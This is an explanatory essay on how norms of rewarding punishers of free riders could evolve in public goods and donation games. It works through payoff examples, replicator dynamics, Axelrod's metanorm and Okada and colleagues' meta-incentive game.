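# Rewarding those who punish free riders: how such norms could evolve in public goods games

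## Why punishing free riders creates a second free-rider problem

A public goods game is a model of collective effort. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot, the pot grows by a fixed factor (the multiplier), and every member gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. Evolutionary theorists use it to study how cooperation could arise among unrelated people in activities such as collective hunting or defending a settlement, where people can benefit without doing any of the work.

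A free rider, or defector, takes a share of the public good without contributing to it. Punishing free riders can keep contributions up, but the punisher gives up something while the whole group benefits, so people can also free ride by leaving the punishing to others. One proposed remedy is a norm of rewarding those who punish. Such a norm would have to start with a few people, and whether it could spread depends heavily on who pays the reward.

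### The basic game

In a group of five, each player can contribute 1 to a pot that is tripled and split equally. If all five contribute, the pot grows from 5 to 15, so each player receives 3 and nets 2. If one player defects, the pot grows from 4 to 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The defector nets the full 2.4, while each contributor nets 1.4.

The defector gains 0.4 by holding back (2.4 instead of 2). This gain is the same whatever the others do, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who made it. If all five players hold back for this reason, the pot stays empty and everyone gets 0. In a very large population, a player gains by contributing only when the multiplier exceeds the group size, and here the multiplier is 3, well below the group size of five. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026)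 extends this classical rule to games whose multiplier varies with the number of contributors.

Real players are more generous than this at first. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes experiments in which many people contribute in the early rounds, but contributions then decline and eventually stop.

### Adding peer punishment

In peer punishment, an individual pays a cost to reduce a particular free rider's payoff after seeing what that person did. Suppose that some players, the punishers, contribute 1 and then each pay 0.3 to fine each defector in their group 0.5. These values are close to published ones. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses the same group size, multiplier and punishing cost, but a heavier fine of 1. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) uses the same fine of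 0.5, but a much lower cost of 0.03.

A defector who faces four punishers takes 2.4 from the pot and pays four fines, ending with 0.4. Contributing would have brought 2, so the threat is easily large enough to deter. (Even one punisher among four contributors would do, since the defector would then end with 1.9.)

When a single punisher plays with four defectors, the pot holds 3 after multiplication and each player takes 0.6. The punisher has paid 1 to contribute and 1.2 to fine the four defectors, and ends with a payoff of −1.6.

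| Group of five | Defector | Contributor who does not punish | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 contributors | – | 2 | – |
| 4 contributors, 1 defector | 2.4 | 1.4 | – |
| 4 punishers, 1 defector | 0.4 | – | 1.1 |
| 3 punishers, 1 contributor, 1 defector | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 punisher, 4 defectors | 0.1 | – | −1.6 |
| 5 defectors | 0 | – | – |

In the fourth row, three punishers have made defection unprofitable, but the highest earner is the contributor who does not punish. Theorists call this person a second-order free rider, someone who contributes to the public good but leaves the cost of punishing (or rewarding) to others. With the same other group members, a contributor who does not punish earns 0.3 more than a punisher for every defector present, and the same if there are no defectors.

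### How a behaviour spreads

Payoffs in a single group do not settle what happens in a population. For that, most of the models use replicator dynamics, in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population average:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(F_i - \bar{F})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $F_i$ is the strategy's average payoff and $\bar{F}$ is the average payoff across the population. The equation does not require genes or careful calculation. Hauert and colleagues note in their 2004 survey that it also describes a large population in which each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and, if that person's payoff is higher, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

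A rare strategy can invade if it earns more than the population average. Punishers cannot invade a population of defectors, because the average payoff there is 0, while a rare punisher almost always lands in a group with four defectors and earns −1.6.

Punishers do better once they are numerous. Suppose that the population contains only punishers and defectors and that groups form at random. When punishers make up exactly half of the population, both types earn 0.2 on average. Otherwise, whichever type is in the majority earns more and takes over. The system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes and the starting frequencies determine which one the population reaches. Sasaki and Uchida show that a lower cost of punishing or a heavier fine moves the tipping point down. With their cost of 0.03, it falls from one half to about one quarter. No finite fine brings it to zero, however,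 so a handful of punishers always starts below it.

The remaining force is drift, in which a behaviour becomes more or less common by chance rather than because of its payoff. Drift matters most when two strategies have the same payoff, because selection then does not correct random changes.

### Staying common and getting started

Whether punishment could become common and whether it could last once it was common are separate questions. A mechanism that explains one can easily fail to explain the other.

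In a population made up entirely of punishers, a rare defector earns 0.4 while everyone else earns 2, so defectors cannot spread. Contributors who do not punish may spread by drift, because they earn exactly what punishers earn when there are no defectors, and at first they do no harm. A rare defector gains 0.4 by not contributing but expects fines of 2 multiplied by the share of punishers among the other players. The formula of Hauert and colleagues therefore puts the safe minimum at one punisher in every five contributors, below which defection becomes profitable again.

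Selection makes the problem worse. Whenever a few defectors appear, by mistake or by migration, punishers give up some of their payoff to fine them and the other contributors do not. When defectors make up 1 percent of the population, a punisher earns only 0.012 less per game than a contributor who does not punish. But punishers never earn more than these second-order free riders, so each outbreak of defection slightly reduces punishers' share of the contributors. Sasaki and Uchida, and Hauert and colleagues, both conclude that repeated small disturbances eventually let defectors take over the population.

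Hauert and colleagues found the same result in their 2007 simulations, even with the fine at 1. In a population of 100 where everyone had to play, defectors eventually took over, even though every player started as a punisher. When players rarely switched strategies at random, the population spent almost all its time in defection. Punishers persisted only when random switching was fairly common, because it kept introducing defectors, whose presence stopped second-order free riders from spreading through drift.

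Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, give the basic reason why punishment is hard to get started, which is that rare punishers do not outnumber their targets and usually bear the burden alone. They propose that punishers first signal their willingness and then punish only if enough others signal too, which spares a rare punisher most of that burden. Even so, their main case has two stable outcomes when group members are unrelated, and punishment spreads from rarity only if members are somewhat related. People do seem able to learn this sort of coordination. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran series of ten-person groups in which written advice or returning members linked each group to the next, and coordinated punishment of defectors developed over these generations.

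Theorists have also changed the game. Hauert and colleagues let people decline to play and take a small safe income, and punishers then prevailed 72 percent of the time in a population of 100. That result seems to depend on a small population. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, find that rare punishers cannot invade very large populations even when participation is optional. Players could instead exclude free riders from the benefit. With the numbers above, a lone player who excluded four defectors at 0.3 each would keep the whole pot of 3 and end with 0.8, so exclusion can invade when rare, as Sasaki and Uchida show. But this only works if the group can keep people from using the good, which is not possible for many public goods.

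### Axelrod's meta-norm and the regress

An older idea is to punish those who fail to punish. In his 1986 paper on the evolution of norms, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 agents who could defect, which gained them 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. An agent who saw a defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Each agent had a level of boldness (its readiness to defect) and of vengefulness (its readiness to punish), and the more successful agents left more copies of themselves. Axelrod concluded that punishment by itself would not sustain the norm. He then added a "metanorm", under which an agent who saw a defection and did not punish it could itself be punished on the same terms. The norm against defecting took hold in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

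Axelrod's runs were too short to show whether the norm would last. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated his simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When defections are rare, agents who would not punish them are rarely caught, so vengefulness drifts, sometimes so low that the next defectors go unpunished. Cutting both the cost of meta-punishing and the penalty it imposes to a tenth made the norm collapse quickly. Raising the gain from defection to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent defections created more occasions for meta-punishment.

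The simulation also assumes that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both the punishing of defectors and the punishing of non-punishers, so no agent can do the first without the second. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Punishing a non-punisher lowers the punisher's own payoff. Someone who punishes defectors but leaves the non-punishers to others avoids that loss, so a third level of punishment is needed to deter them, and then a fourth. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, observe that each added level only moves the problem up by one, and they regard an infinite series of levels as a mathematical trick, not a description of how people behave.

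Punishing non-punishers is also difficult in practice, because when nobody defects, nobody can tell a punisher from a contributor who would not have punished. According to *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), second-order peer punishment then has nothing to act on, contributors who don't punish may take over by drift, and defectors can return. Letting punishers also fine non-punishers made little difference in simulations by Hauert and colleagues, because punishers, defectors and other contributors were rarely all present at once.

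Henrich and Boyd see a way to stop the regress. People punish at each level only after someone fails at the level below, so if failures are rare, the cost of punishing shrinks very quickly at higher levels. A weak tendency to copy the majority can then outweigh that cost. If people fail to act as they intend 1 time in 100, punishing costs 0.3 and the fine is 0.5, their approximation implies that conformity needs only about 0.6 percent of the weight in determining what people copy to keep first-level punishment common. I find no similar help here for a rare punisher, since copying the majority favours what most people already do.

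### Paying punishers instead

Second-order free riders are easier to catch when a group funds punishment in advance. In pool punishment, members contribute to a punishment fund before they play the public goods game, much as taxes fund police and courts. Anyone who has not contributed can be identified even if nobody defects in the game, and the fund can punish them too. Sasaki and colleagues report that this makes pool punishment better than peer punishment at keeping cooperation stable. But it does not help cooperation get started, because in their model, without rewards, a rare contributor to the fund cannot invade a population of defectors.

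The other option is to reward people who enforce a norm, rather than punish those who don't, as Axelrod proposed. The term "meta-norm" now covers any norm about how to treat people according to whether they enforce another norm, so it includes rewarding enforcers. A second-order reward is a benefit given to someone for punishing a free rider or rewarding a contributor. Sasaki and colleagues could point to only a few studies of a meta-norm that rewards peer punishers.

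In the five-player game, a lone punisher among defectors needs a reward of more than 1.6 per game for punishing to be worthwhile. Where defectors make up only 1 percent of the population, any reward above 0.012 puts punishers ahead of contributors who do not punish. Small rewards are therefore enough once the norm is common, but large ones are needed at the start, when few people would want to give them.

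The two main candidates to bear that cost are peers and a reward fund. Peers can give a benefit to someone they know has punished a free rider. The best-known model of this arrangement has two stable outcomes, and the norm needs chance to spread when it is rare. A reward fund, often enlarged by an outside source, is shared among those who contributed to the public good. This arrangement can spread from rarity under stated conditions.

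## Peers who follow the norm reward its enforcers

Peer reward shifts some of the cost of punishing to people who follow a norm and benefit when others do too. Kendal, Feldman and Aoki (2006) built the best-known model of this in *Cultural coevolution of norm adoption and enforcement when punishers are rewarded*. They track whether each person in a single group has adopted the norm and whether that person punishes violators. The norm could be almost any rule. In a public goods game, the rule would be to contribute, and the violators would be free riders.

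The model is recursive, meaning it calculates how common each trait is from how common it was one step earlier. A meta-norm helps punishers by raising their viability, or chance of survival. Kendal and colleagues compare two meta-norms. In their Reward Model, people who follow the norm reward punishers for punishing violators. In their Punishment Model, punishers punish anyone who does not punish.

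Both models are bistable. In one stable outcome, everyone has adopted the norm and everyone punishes, but a population gets there only from certain starting frequencies, and a few norm-following punishers among violators are not enough. Kendal and colleagues then added chance with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random events many times over. They found that drift may carry both traits from rarity to frequencies at which selection makes them universal. This typically happened under a wider range of conditions when norm-followers rewarded punishers than when punishers punished non-punishers.

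### Two tipping points

Two outcomes are stable because each trait benefits its carriers only when the other is common. A small example illustrates this, though neither its game nor its numbers come from Kendal and colleagues.

In each round, everyone has one chance to follow the norm or violate it. A second person, picked at random, sees what happened, and a third sees how the second responds. Following the norm costs $c = 1$. If the second person is a punisher, they pay $k = 1$ to fine a violator $F = 3$. If the third person follows the norm, they reward that punisher with $r = 2$. For now, suppose giving the reward costs nothing.

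Let $p$ be the share of people who follow the norm and $q$ the share who punish. A violator expects to lose $qF$ in fines, so following the norm pays when

$$q > \frac{c}{F} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

For each violator fined, a punisher spends $k$ and expects to get back $pr$, so punishing pays when

$$p > \frac{k}{r} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

(The same calculation gave one punisher in five for the five-player game.)

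Both traits spread if more than half of the population follows the norm and more than a third punishes. Both shrink if both shares are below these thresholds. A lone norm-following punisher among violators loses 1 by following and another 1 by punishing, and almost never meets anyone who would reward it. A bigger reward lowers the threshold for punishing, to one tenth if $r = 10$, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

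When only one share is above its threshold, one trait grows while the other shrinks, and the outcome depends on which share crosses its threshold first. Suppose 90 percent follow the norm and 20 percent punish. There are too few punishers to deter violations, so violations spread. But most onlookers still follow the norm and reward punishers, so punishers spread too. Under replicator dynamics, with the two traits copied independently, the share who follow the norm drops to about 70 percent before punishers reach one third. It then recovers until everyone follows the norm and about 53 percent punish.

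Without the reward, the same population would have collapsed, because the share of punishers would have fallen in every round with a violator. Probably the best argument for peer reward is that it can restore enforcement that has become too weak to deter violators, provided that most people still follow the norm. In this example, it can do so from as few as 15 percent punishers if almost everyone follows the norm at that point.

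Punishers stop spreading at 53 percent because, with nobody left to punish, they have no costs and collect no rewards. Kendal and colleagues similarly report that, under both of their meta-norms, the population can be stable across a continuous range of punishment frequencies when norm-adopters always observe the norm. If people sometimes broke the norm by mistake, punishers in the example would keep earning rewards and spreading until everyone punished.

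### Getting started by chance

The example also shows why a reward alone does not get the norm started. Where 90 percent follow the norm, even the first punisher comes out ahead, by 0.08 per round. But following the norm lowers a person's payoff by far more than the fines one punisher can impose, so people abandon it much faster than punishers multiply. If punishers start at 1 percent, they reach only about 1.2 percent before the share of norm-followers falls to one half. From that point punishers no longer come out ahead, and both punishing and norm-following disappear.

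Drift can bridge this gap in a small group, where many people may happen to imitate someone with an unusual habit. If payoffs made no difference, a trait held by one person in a group of 20 would have about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching half the group before it died out. In a group of 1,000, the chance would be about 1 in 500.

Those odds are too high, because payoffs matter and both traits lose while they are rare. A larger group also has more people in whom a new trait might appear, which partly makes up for the lower odds of each one spreading. Selection is the bigger obstacle. In a small group, a few lucky rounds of copying can outweigh the losses. In a large group, luck averages out and the losses nearly always decide the result. The infinitely large populations that Sasaki and colleagues study have no drift, so a bistable system that starts below its tipping point stays there.

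The two traits do not both have to pass their thresholds by chance, though. If 18 people in a group of 20 already follow the norm, perhaps because of earlier drift, four punishers would be enough in the example, compared with seven if only half the group follows it.

In the model of Kendal and colleagues, a rare norm can spread, but only if chance first brings the population to a starting point from which the norm succeeds. The reward enlarges the set of such starting points. Drift can also make punishers rare again once everyone follows the norm, as happened to Axelrod's meta-norm in long simulations. Rewards from norm-followers reduce this danger, since renewed violations bring the rewards back, but a population that had drifted to 5 percent punishers would still collapse in the example above.

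### Why reward may work more widely than punishment

Much of the difference between the two models probably comes from who applies the meta-norm. In the Reward Model, norm-followers create the pressure to punish, and they may be numerous even when punishers are few. In the Punishment Model, that pressure comes from punishers themselves, so it is weakest when they are few and it is most needed.

We can compare them in the example by replacing the reward of 2 with a fine of 2 for anyone who lets a violator off. Only a third person who is a punisher imposes this fine. Punishing then has the higher payoff only when more than half of the population punishes, however many people follow the norm. The table gives the share of punishers needed at the start for everyone to end up following the norm. It leaves out the cost of giving the reward or fining a non-punisher.

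| Share following the norm at the start | Punishers needed if norm-followers reward them | Punishers needed if they fine non-punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% | 40% |

Reward does much better when most people already follow the norm, and worse when few do, because then there is almost nobody to give rewards. A wide advantage for reward, such as Kendal and colleagues found, therefore does not imply an advantage from every starting point.

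The advantage is also conditional in a later model. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2015) analyses an infinitely large population in which one person can help another at a cost of 1, an observer can respond to that choice, and a second observer can respond to the first. In the version closest to peer reward for punishers, first observers fine people who refuse to help, and second observers reward those who impose the fines. Another version replaces the reward with a fine for observers who fail to punish. In both versions, anyone who punishes people for refusing to help also responds to other observers, by rewarding punishers in the first version and fining non-punishers in the second.

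At every level, an incentive costs a fixed fraction of what the level below it costs and changes the recipient's payoff by a fixed multiple of its own cost. If contributing costs 1, the fraction is one half and the multiple is 5, then punishing costs 0.5 and takes 2.5 from a free rider, while rewarding costs 0.25 and gives a punisher 1.25. With these values, the equations of Okada and colleagues give the following minimum shares of punishers in a population of only punishers and free riders.

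| Incentives available | Each incentive worth 3 times its cost | Each incentive worth 5 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for free riders only | 75% | 50% |
| Fines for free riders and for non-punishers | 68% | 43% |
| Fines for free riders and rewards for punishers | 70% | 42% |

Either meta-norm lowers the tipping point, but neither comes close to removing it. Reward has the lower tipping point only when an incentive is worth more than 4.2 times what it costs, and even then the difference is small. That condition is demanding, since a gift of money is worth about as much as it costs. Okada and colleagues question whether a reward can be worth more to its recipient than it costs the giver, whereas a fine can plausibly take away more than it costs to impose. Timely help or public praise might meet the condition.

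Part of the contrast with Kendal and colleagues comes from who rewards punishers. In their Reward Model, everyone who observes the norm does. In the version by Okada and colleagues, only punishers do, so the rewards dwindle as punishers become rare, just as fines for non-punishers do. Okada and colleagues also find that this version cannot sustain cooperation indefinitely, because punishers can still drift out of the population once free riders are gone.

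### Violators who punish

Someone who punishes violators may not follow the norm themselves. In *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, Nakamaru combines the two traits into four types: cooperators who punish, cooperators who do not, defectors who do neither, and "selfish punishers", who defect and punish other defectors. With such people in the population, the two traits can become associated, so that whether someone follows the norm helps predict whether they punish.

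Kendal and colleagues found that a large negative association between following the norm and punishing can evolve under some conditions, but only in the Reward Model. Suppose that in a group of 100, 50 people follow the norm and 50 people punish. With no association, about 25 would do both. With a strong negative association, perhaps 5 would, and violators would do most of the punishing.

The example suggests why this happens only with rewards. When most people follow the norm but fewer than a third punish, people do better by violating the norm and by punishing other violators. At 80 percent norm-followers and 20 percent punishers, a violator who punishes loses 0.6 per round in fines and gains 0.12 from punishing, for a net loss of 0.48, while a norm-follower who does not punish loses 1. The type with the highest payoff therefore breaks the norm and collects rewards from those who follow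 it.

With fines for non-punishers, the same combination is never the best. Punishing pays only when more than half of the population punishes, and by then violating the norm is a losing choice. (A much heavier fine for non-punishers could change that, so the example illustrates the result without proving it in general.)

This pattern could also arise without rewards. *Selfish Punishment* (2007) reports a simulation in which altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, and cites examples of selfish punishment among wasps, birds and humans. The pattern complicates peer reward because people who contribute to a public good could end up paying free riders to fine other free riders. Those payments may still be worthwhile while the fines deter, but they don't reward contributing unless norm-followers check that a person has both contributed and punished before paying.

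### The cost of paying punishers

So far, the rewards in the example have been free to give. Suppose instead that each one costs its giver $s$. A norm-follower who watches how someone else responds will see a punishment with probability $q(1-p)$, because this requires both a violator and a punisher. Following the norm now costs $c + sq(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only when

$$q > \frac{c}{F - s(1-p)}.$$

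If the reward is a simple transfer, with $s = r = 2$, the threshold rises from 33 percent to 50 percent when half the population follows the norm. The threshold is only 36 percent when 90 percent follow the norm, because there are few violators and therefore few punishments to reward, and 83 percent when 10 percent follow it. The condition for punishing does not change, because a punisher receives the same reward as before.

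Costly rewards therefore do the most damage at the start. In a population full of violators, the few people who follow the norm have to bear the cost of rewarding every punishment they see, which makes the norm less attractive. A low-cost reward would avoid most of this problem. If thanking a punisher in public costs 0.2 and the punisher values it at 2, the threshold at the halfway point is about 34 percent, but this requires the punisher to value the thanks at ten times their cost.

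### When norm-followers refuse to pay

This calculation still assumes that everyone who follows the norm rewards punishers. The Reward Model makes the same assumption. It treats punishing as a separate trait, so a person can adopt the norm without punishing, but it includes rewarding punishers in the norm itself, so no one who follows the norm can withhold the reward.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that peers who follow the norm reward its enforcers. Without it, rewards face the same second-order free-rider problem as punishment, as *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (2022) notes. Sasaki and colleagues see the core problem as whether the effort to reward punishers can itself evolve.

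If norm-followers in the example decide separately whether to pay punishers, someone who refuses saves $2q(1-p)$ per round and loses nothing, since nobody penalises the refusal. That saving is only 0.01 when 1 percent of acts violate the norm and half of the population punishes. But people who refuse never earn less than those who pay, so the share who pay falls whenever anyone punishes a violator.

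The decline in rewarding is easy to miss at first because punishers can become more common while it happens. Suppose mistakes keep violations at 1 percent, half the population punishes, and 99 percent would reward punishers. Punishing is still profitable, so replicator dynamics take punishers up to about 90 percent while the share who would reward them falls to one half. After this peak, the expected reward no longer covers the cost of punishing, and punishers decline too. By the time they drop below one third, where deliberate violations become profitable, fewer than 1 percent of people still reward punishers.

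Okada and colleagues say explicitly that their solution depends on excluding third-order free riders, who would punish defectors but leave the second-level incentives to others. They say such people would destabilise cooperation again. In both models, people keep paying because the payment is bundled with another behaviour, which is following the norm in Kendal and colleagues' model and punishing in Okada and colleagues' model.

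A bundle like this might exist in practice. Someone who has learned that littering is wrong may also have learned to thank people who object to it, and may never treat the two as separate decisions. Refusing to reward enforcers also saves little once violations are rare, so a weak tendency to copy the majority could keep nearly everyone rewarding them. Neither possibility helps a new norm much, because refusing saves far more when violations are common, and the majority does not yet reward enforcers. Other theorists have tried rewarding the rewarders, which gives people a reason to reward enforcers but adds another reward that someone has to provide.

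## Rewarding punishers fails unless rewarders are rewarded too

Okada and colleagues built the most systematic model of rewards for rewarders, which they call the meta-incentive game. It covers every combination of fines and rewards at two levels, including the two versions compared above with the model of Kendal and colleagues. They find that rewards for punishers cannot protect cooperation from drift, but cooperation can become stable if people also reward contributors and are rewarded for doing so. The game does not include rewards for people who reward punishers.

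### How the game works

The meta-incentive game is a donation game, not a public goods game. It has three stages: a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to help a recipient, a first observer responds to the donor, and a second observer responds to the first. Both observers can use rewards or fines, and everyone knows what the others did.

Refusing to help is this game's form of free riding, but its numbers do not apply to a public goods game. A donor gets back none of what they give, whereas a contributor in the five-player game got back 0.6 of each 1 contributed. A refusal also brings at most one fine, while a free rider in a group of five could receive four.

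As before, each incentive costs a fixed fraction $\delta$ of what the incentive one level below it costs, where the discount $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. It changes the recipient's payoff by a fixed multiple $\mu$ of its own cost, where the cost-effect ratio $\mu$ is above 1.

The game has three strategies. Incentive-providers help and give every incentive included in that version of the game, at both levels. Second-order free riders help but give no incentives. Free riders neither help nor give incentives.

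The game has 24 versions, each combining one option for punishment with one for rewards. On the punishment side, there may be no fines for free riders. If there are fines, second observers may ignore how first observers respond to free riders, fine those who fail to punish, reward those who punish, or do both. That makes five options. Rewards for helping have five matching options, which gives 25 combinations, including one with no incentives that is left out.

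| Rewards for helping | Versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Cooperation can last for a time, but drift can end it |
| Rewards for helpers, with no incentive to give them | 5 | Everyone ends up free riding |
| Rewards for helpers, with an incentive to give them | 15 | Universal cooperation is stable if incentives are effective enough |

Okada and colleagues count four groups, because one of the last 15 versions approaches its two stable outcomes differently. That version doesn't fine free riders, but it rewards people who reward helpers and fines people who don't. A version's row depends only on what happens to helpers and the people who reward them, so rewarding punishers never moves a version to another row.

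### Rewarded punishers against free riders

In the version that Okada and colleagues label PR, first observers fine free riders and second observers reward them for it. Suppose that a share $x$ of the population are incentive-providers and everyone else is a free rider. Over one turn in each role, a provider's payoff differs from a free rider's in four ways:

- The provider pays 1 to help.
- The provider pays $\delta$ to fine a free rider, which happens in a share $1-x$ of games.
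- The provider avoids a fine of $\mu\delta$, which a free rider expects from a share $x$ of observers.
- The provider pays $\delta^2$ to reward a punisher in a share $x(1-x)$ of games, and receives $\mu\delta^2$ for punishing equally often.

The benefit of receiving help cancels out, because donors help both types equally often. Providers therefore spread when

$$-1-\delta(1-x)+\mu\delta x+(\mu-1)\delta^2x(1-x) > 0.$$

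At $x=0$ the left side is $-1-\delta$, however large $\mu$ is. With $\delta = 1/2$, a lone provider loses 1.5 per game, so PR cannot invade when rare. When almost everyone is a provider, the left side is $\mu\delta - 1$, so providers persist only if the fine for refusing to help exceeds the cost of helping. If it does, PR is bistable, and otherwise free riding always takes over.

The reward for punishers adds only the last term, which is fairly small. It is largest when half of the population are providers, reaching 0.125 with $\delta = 1/2$ and $\mu = 3$, and shrinks towards zero as providers become rare. The term is also zero if a punisher receives exactly what the giver spends. Providers give and receive all of these rewards, so a simple transfer of money leaves them no better off as a group and does not move the tipping point.

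For $\delta = 1/2$, solving for the share at which the two payoffs are equal gives the earlier tipping points for $\mu = 3$ and lower ones for $\mu = 6$:

| Incentives | $\mu = 3$ | $\mu = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for free riders only | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Fines for free riders, rewards for punishers | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fines for free riders, fines for non-punishers | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Rewards for punishers do slightly worse than fines for non-punishers at $\mu = 3$ and slightly better at $\mu = 6$. When a provider is watching, either one makes punishing more attractive by the same amount, $\mu\delta^2$. But a provider of rewards gives up $\delta^2$ every time someone punishes a free rider, while a provider of fines gives up $\delta^2$ every time someone lets a free rider off. A provider therefore gives up less with rewards if fewer than half of the population punish, and less with fines if more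 than half do.

The two arrangements must therefore have the same tipping point when that point is exactly one half. Setting $x = 1/2$ in the condition above and solving for $\mu$ gives the crossover:

$$\mu = 1+\frac{4}{\delta(2+\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 1/2$ this is the 4.2 given earlier, and with $\delta = 1/4$ it is about 8.1.

Okada and colleagues conclude that, if incentives are effective enough, "even a handful" of providers can beat free riders when the second level uses rewards. But the incentives would have to be extraordinarily effective. For 5 percent of the population to be enough with $\delta = 1/2$, each incentive must be worth about 40 times what it costs, so that spending 0.5 takes 20 from a free rider. (With fines for non-punishers, the figure is about 46.)

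### Drift once free riders are gone

Beating free riders does not protect providers from people who help and leave the enforcement to others. If a share $z$ of the population are free riders, a provider in PR earns more than a second-order free rider by

$$z\delta\,[(\mu-1)\delta x-1].$$

When $z = 0$, this is zero for any value of $\mu$, because there is nobody to punish and so the reward is never given. A larger reward therefore cannot break the tie.

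Every mixture of providers and second-order free riders is then an equilibrium, but only some of these mixtures can keep free riders out. A rare free rider saves 1 by not helping and expects to lose $\mu\delta x$ in fines, so a mixture keeps free riders out only while $x$ exceeds $1/(\mu\delta)$. With $\delta = 1/2$, this threshold is two thirds of the population at $\mu = 3$ and one third at $\mu = 6$.

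Selection does not keep the share of providers above this threshold. In a finite population the share drifts, and if it falls below the threshold, the next free riders to appear will spread.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, find the same tie in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Without defectors, their punishers earn exactly as much as ordinary cooperators. If an outside institution pays punishers even slightly more than it pays ordinary cooperators, punishers take over a population of cooperators. This works because the institution pays people for being punishers, whether or not there is anyone to punish, whereas peers in PR pay only for an act of punishment. The institution would need some way to identify punishers when nobody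 defects. In their examples with small payments, a population of defectors was also stable, so the payment could maintain punishment but not start it.

Another remedy is to keep a few free riders around. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, point out that cooperation can last better if free riders never disappear completely, because their presence reveals who punishes. Yamamoto, Okada and Ogawa, in *Effect of defectors for cooperation*, call this a "social vaccine". In a game where people punish non-punishers, a small number of agents who always defect can make cooperation robust. Yamamoto and Okada (2016), in *How to keep punishment to maintain cooperation*, develop the idea mathematically and with simulations.

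Galan and Izquierdo's simulations fit this explanation. In Axelrod's model, each bit of an agent's strategy has a 1 percent chance of changing at random when the agent is copied. When they cut this mutation rate to 0.1 percent, the norm collapsed much sooner. Mutations produced defectors less often, so vengefulness could drift further before new defectors appeared.

A vaccine would not always help in PR, though. The expression above is positive only when $(\mu-1)\delta x$ exceeds 1. With $\delta = 1/2$ and $\mu = 3$, this never happens in a population that contains any free riders. Even a punisher whom everyone else would reward only breaks even, receiving 0.75 and spending 0.5 on punishing and 0.25 on rewarding other punishers. Each appearance of free riders then weakens enforcement a little further. At $\mu = 6$, providers gain more than they spend once they make up more than 40 percent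 of the population, so occasional free riders then restore enforcement.

Suppose that 90 percent of the population are providers and 1 percent are free riders. A provider then earns 0.0005 less per game than a second-order free rider at $\mu = 3$, but about 0.006 more at $\mu = 6$. When incentives are weak, fining non-punishers works better than rewarding punishers. Even at $\mu = 3$, fines favour providers whenever providers make up more than 75 percent of the population and some free riders remain.

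### Why rewards for helpers make things worse

One might try to solve the problem by giving providers something to do when nobody is free riding. In the PR+R version, first observers still fine free riders but also reward donors who help, and second observers still reward punishers.

This looks like a clear improvement against free riders alone. With $\delta = 1/2$, the tipping point falls from 70 to 46 percent at $\mu = 3$, and from 35 to 21 percent at $\mu = 6$, because a donor who refuses to help now misses a reward as well as risking a fine.

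But cooperation collapses in PR+R whatever the values of $\mu$ and $\delta$. When everyone helps, a provider spends $\delta$ on a reward in every game. A second-order free rider spends nothing but still collects the reward for helping. With $\delta = 1/2$, providers therefore earn 0.5 less per game. Making the reward more valuable does not reduce this difference, since both types receive it.

Second-order free riders then replace providers, and the rewards and fines disappear. Helping now costs 1 and brings nothing in return, so free riders take over. In PR, enforcement can survive for a long time with luck, because giving no incentives brings no advantage when everyone helps, whereas in PR+R giving none brings an advantage in every game. Okada and colleagues consider versions like PR+R the worst of the 24.

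The threat of a fine costs nothing when everyone cooperates, which is when rewards for cooperating cost the most. Nguyen and colleagues likewise find that any extra outside payment lets punishers spread among ordinary cooperators, but people who reward cooperation can spread only if the payment exceeds the full cost of the reward they give.

### How rewarding the rewarders helps

PR+RR adds one more incentive. Second observers now also reward first observers who reward a helper. When everyone helps, the difference between a provider's payoff and a second-order free rider's becomes

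$$-\delta+(\mu-1)\delta^2x.$$

Providers spread if this is positive, which requires $x$ to exceed $1/[(\mu-1)\delta]$. That is possible only if $\mu$ is greater than $1+1/\delta$, or 3 when $\delta = 1/2$. At $\mu = 6$, someone who stops giving incentives in a population of providers saves 0.5 on rewarding helpers and 0.25 on rewarding those who reward helpers, but loses a reward of 1.5, for a net loss of 0.75. Selection therefore removes them, and providers no longer depend on luck to stay common.

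Fining people who fail to reward helpers would also work, and the incentives could be weaker. The table shows how effective incentives must be for a population of providers to drive out second-order free riders when $\delta = 1/2$.

| Added to fines for free riders and rewards for punishers | Ratio $\mu$ needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None is enough; payoffs are equal |
| Rewards for helpers | None is enough |
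| Rewards for helpers and for those who reward them | Above 3 |
| Rewards for helpers, fines for those who do not reward them | Above 2 |
| Rewards for helpers, with both incentives to give them | Above 1.5 |

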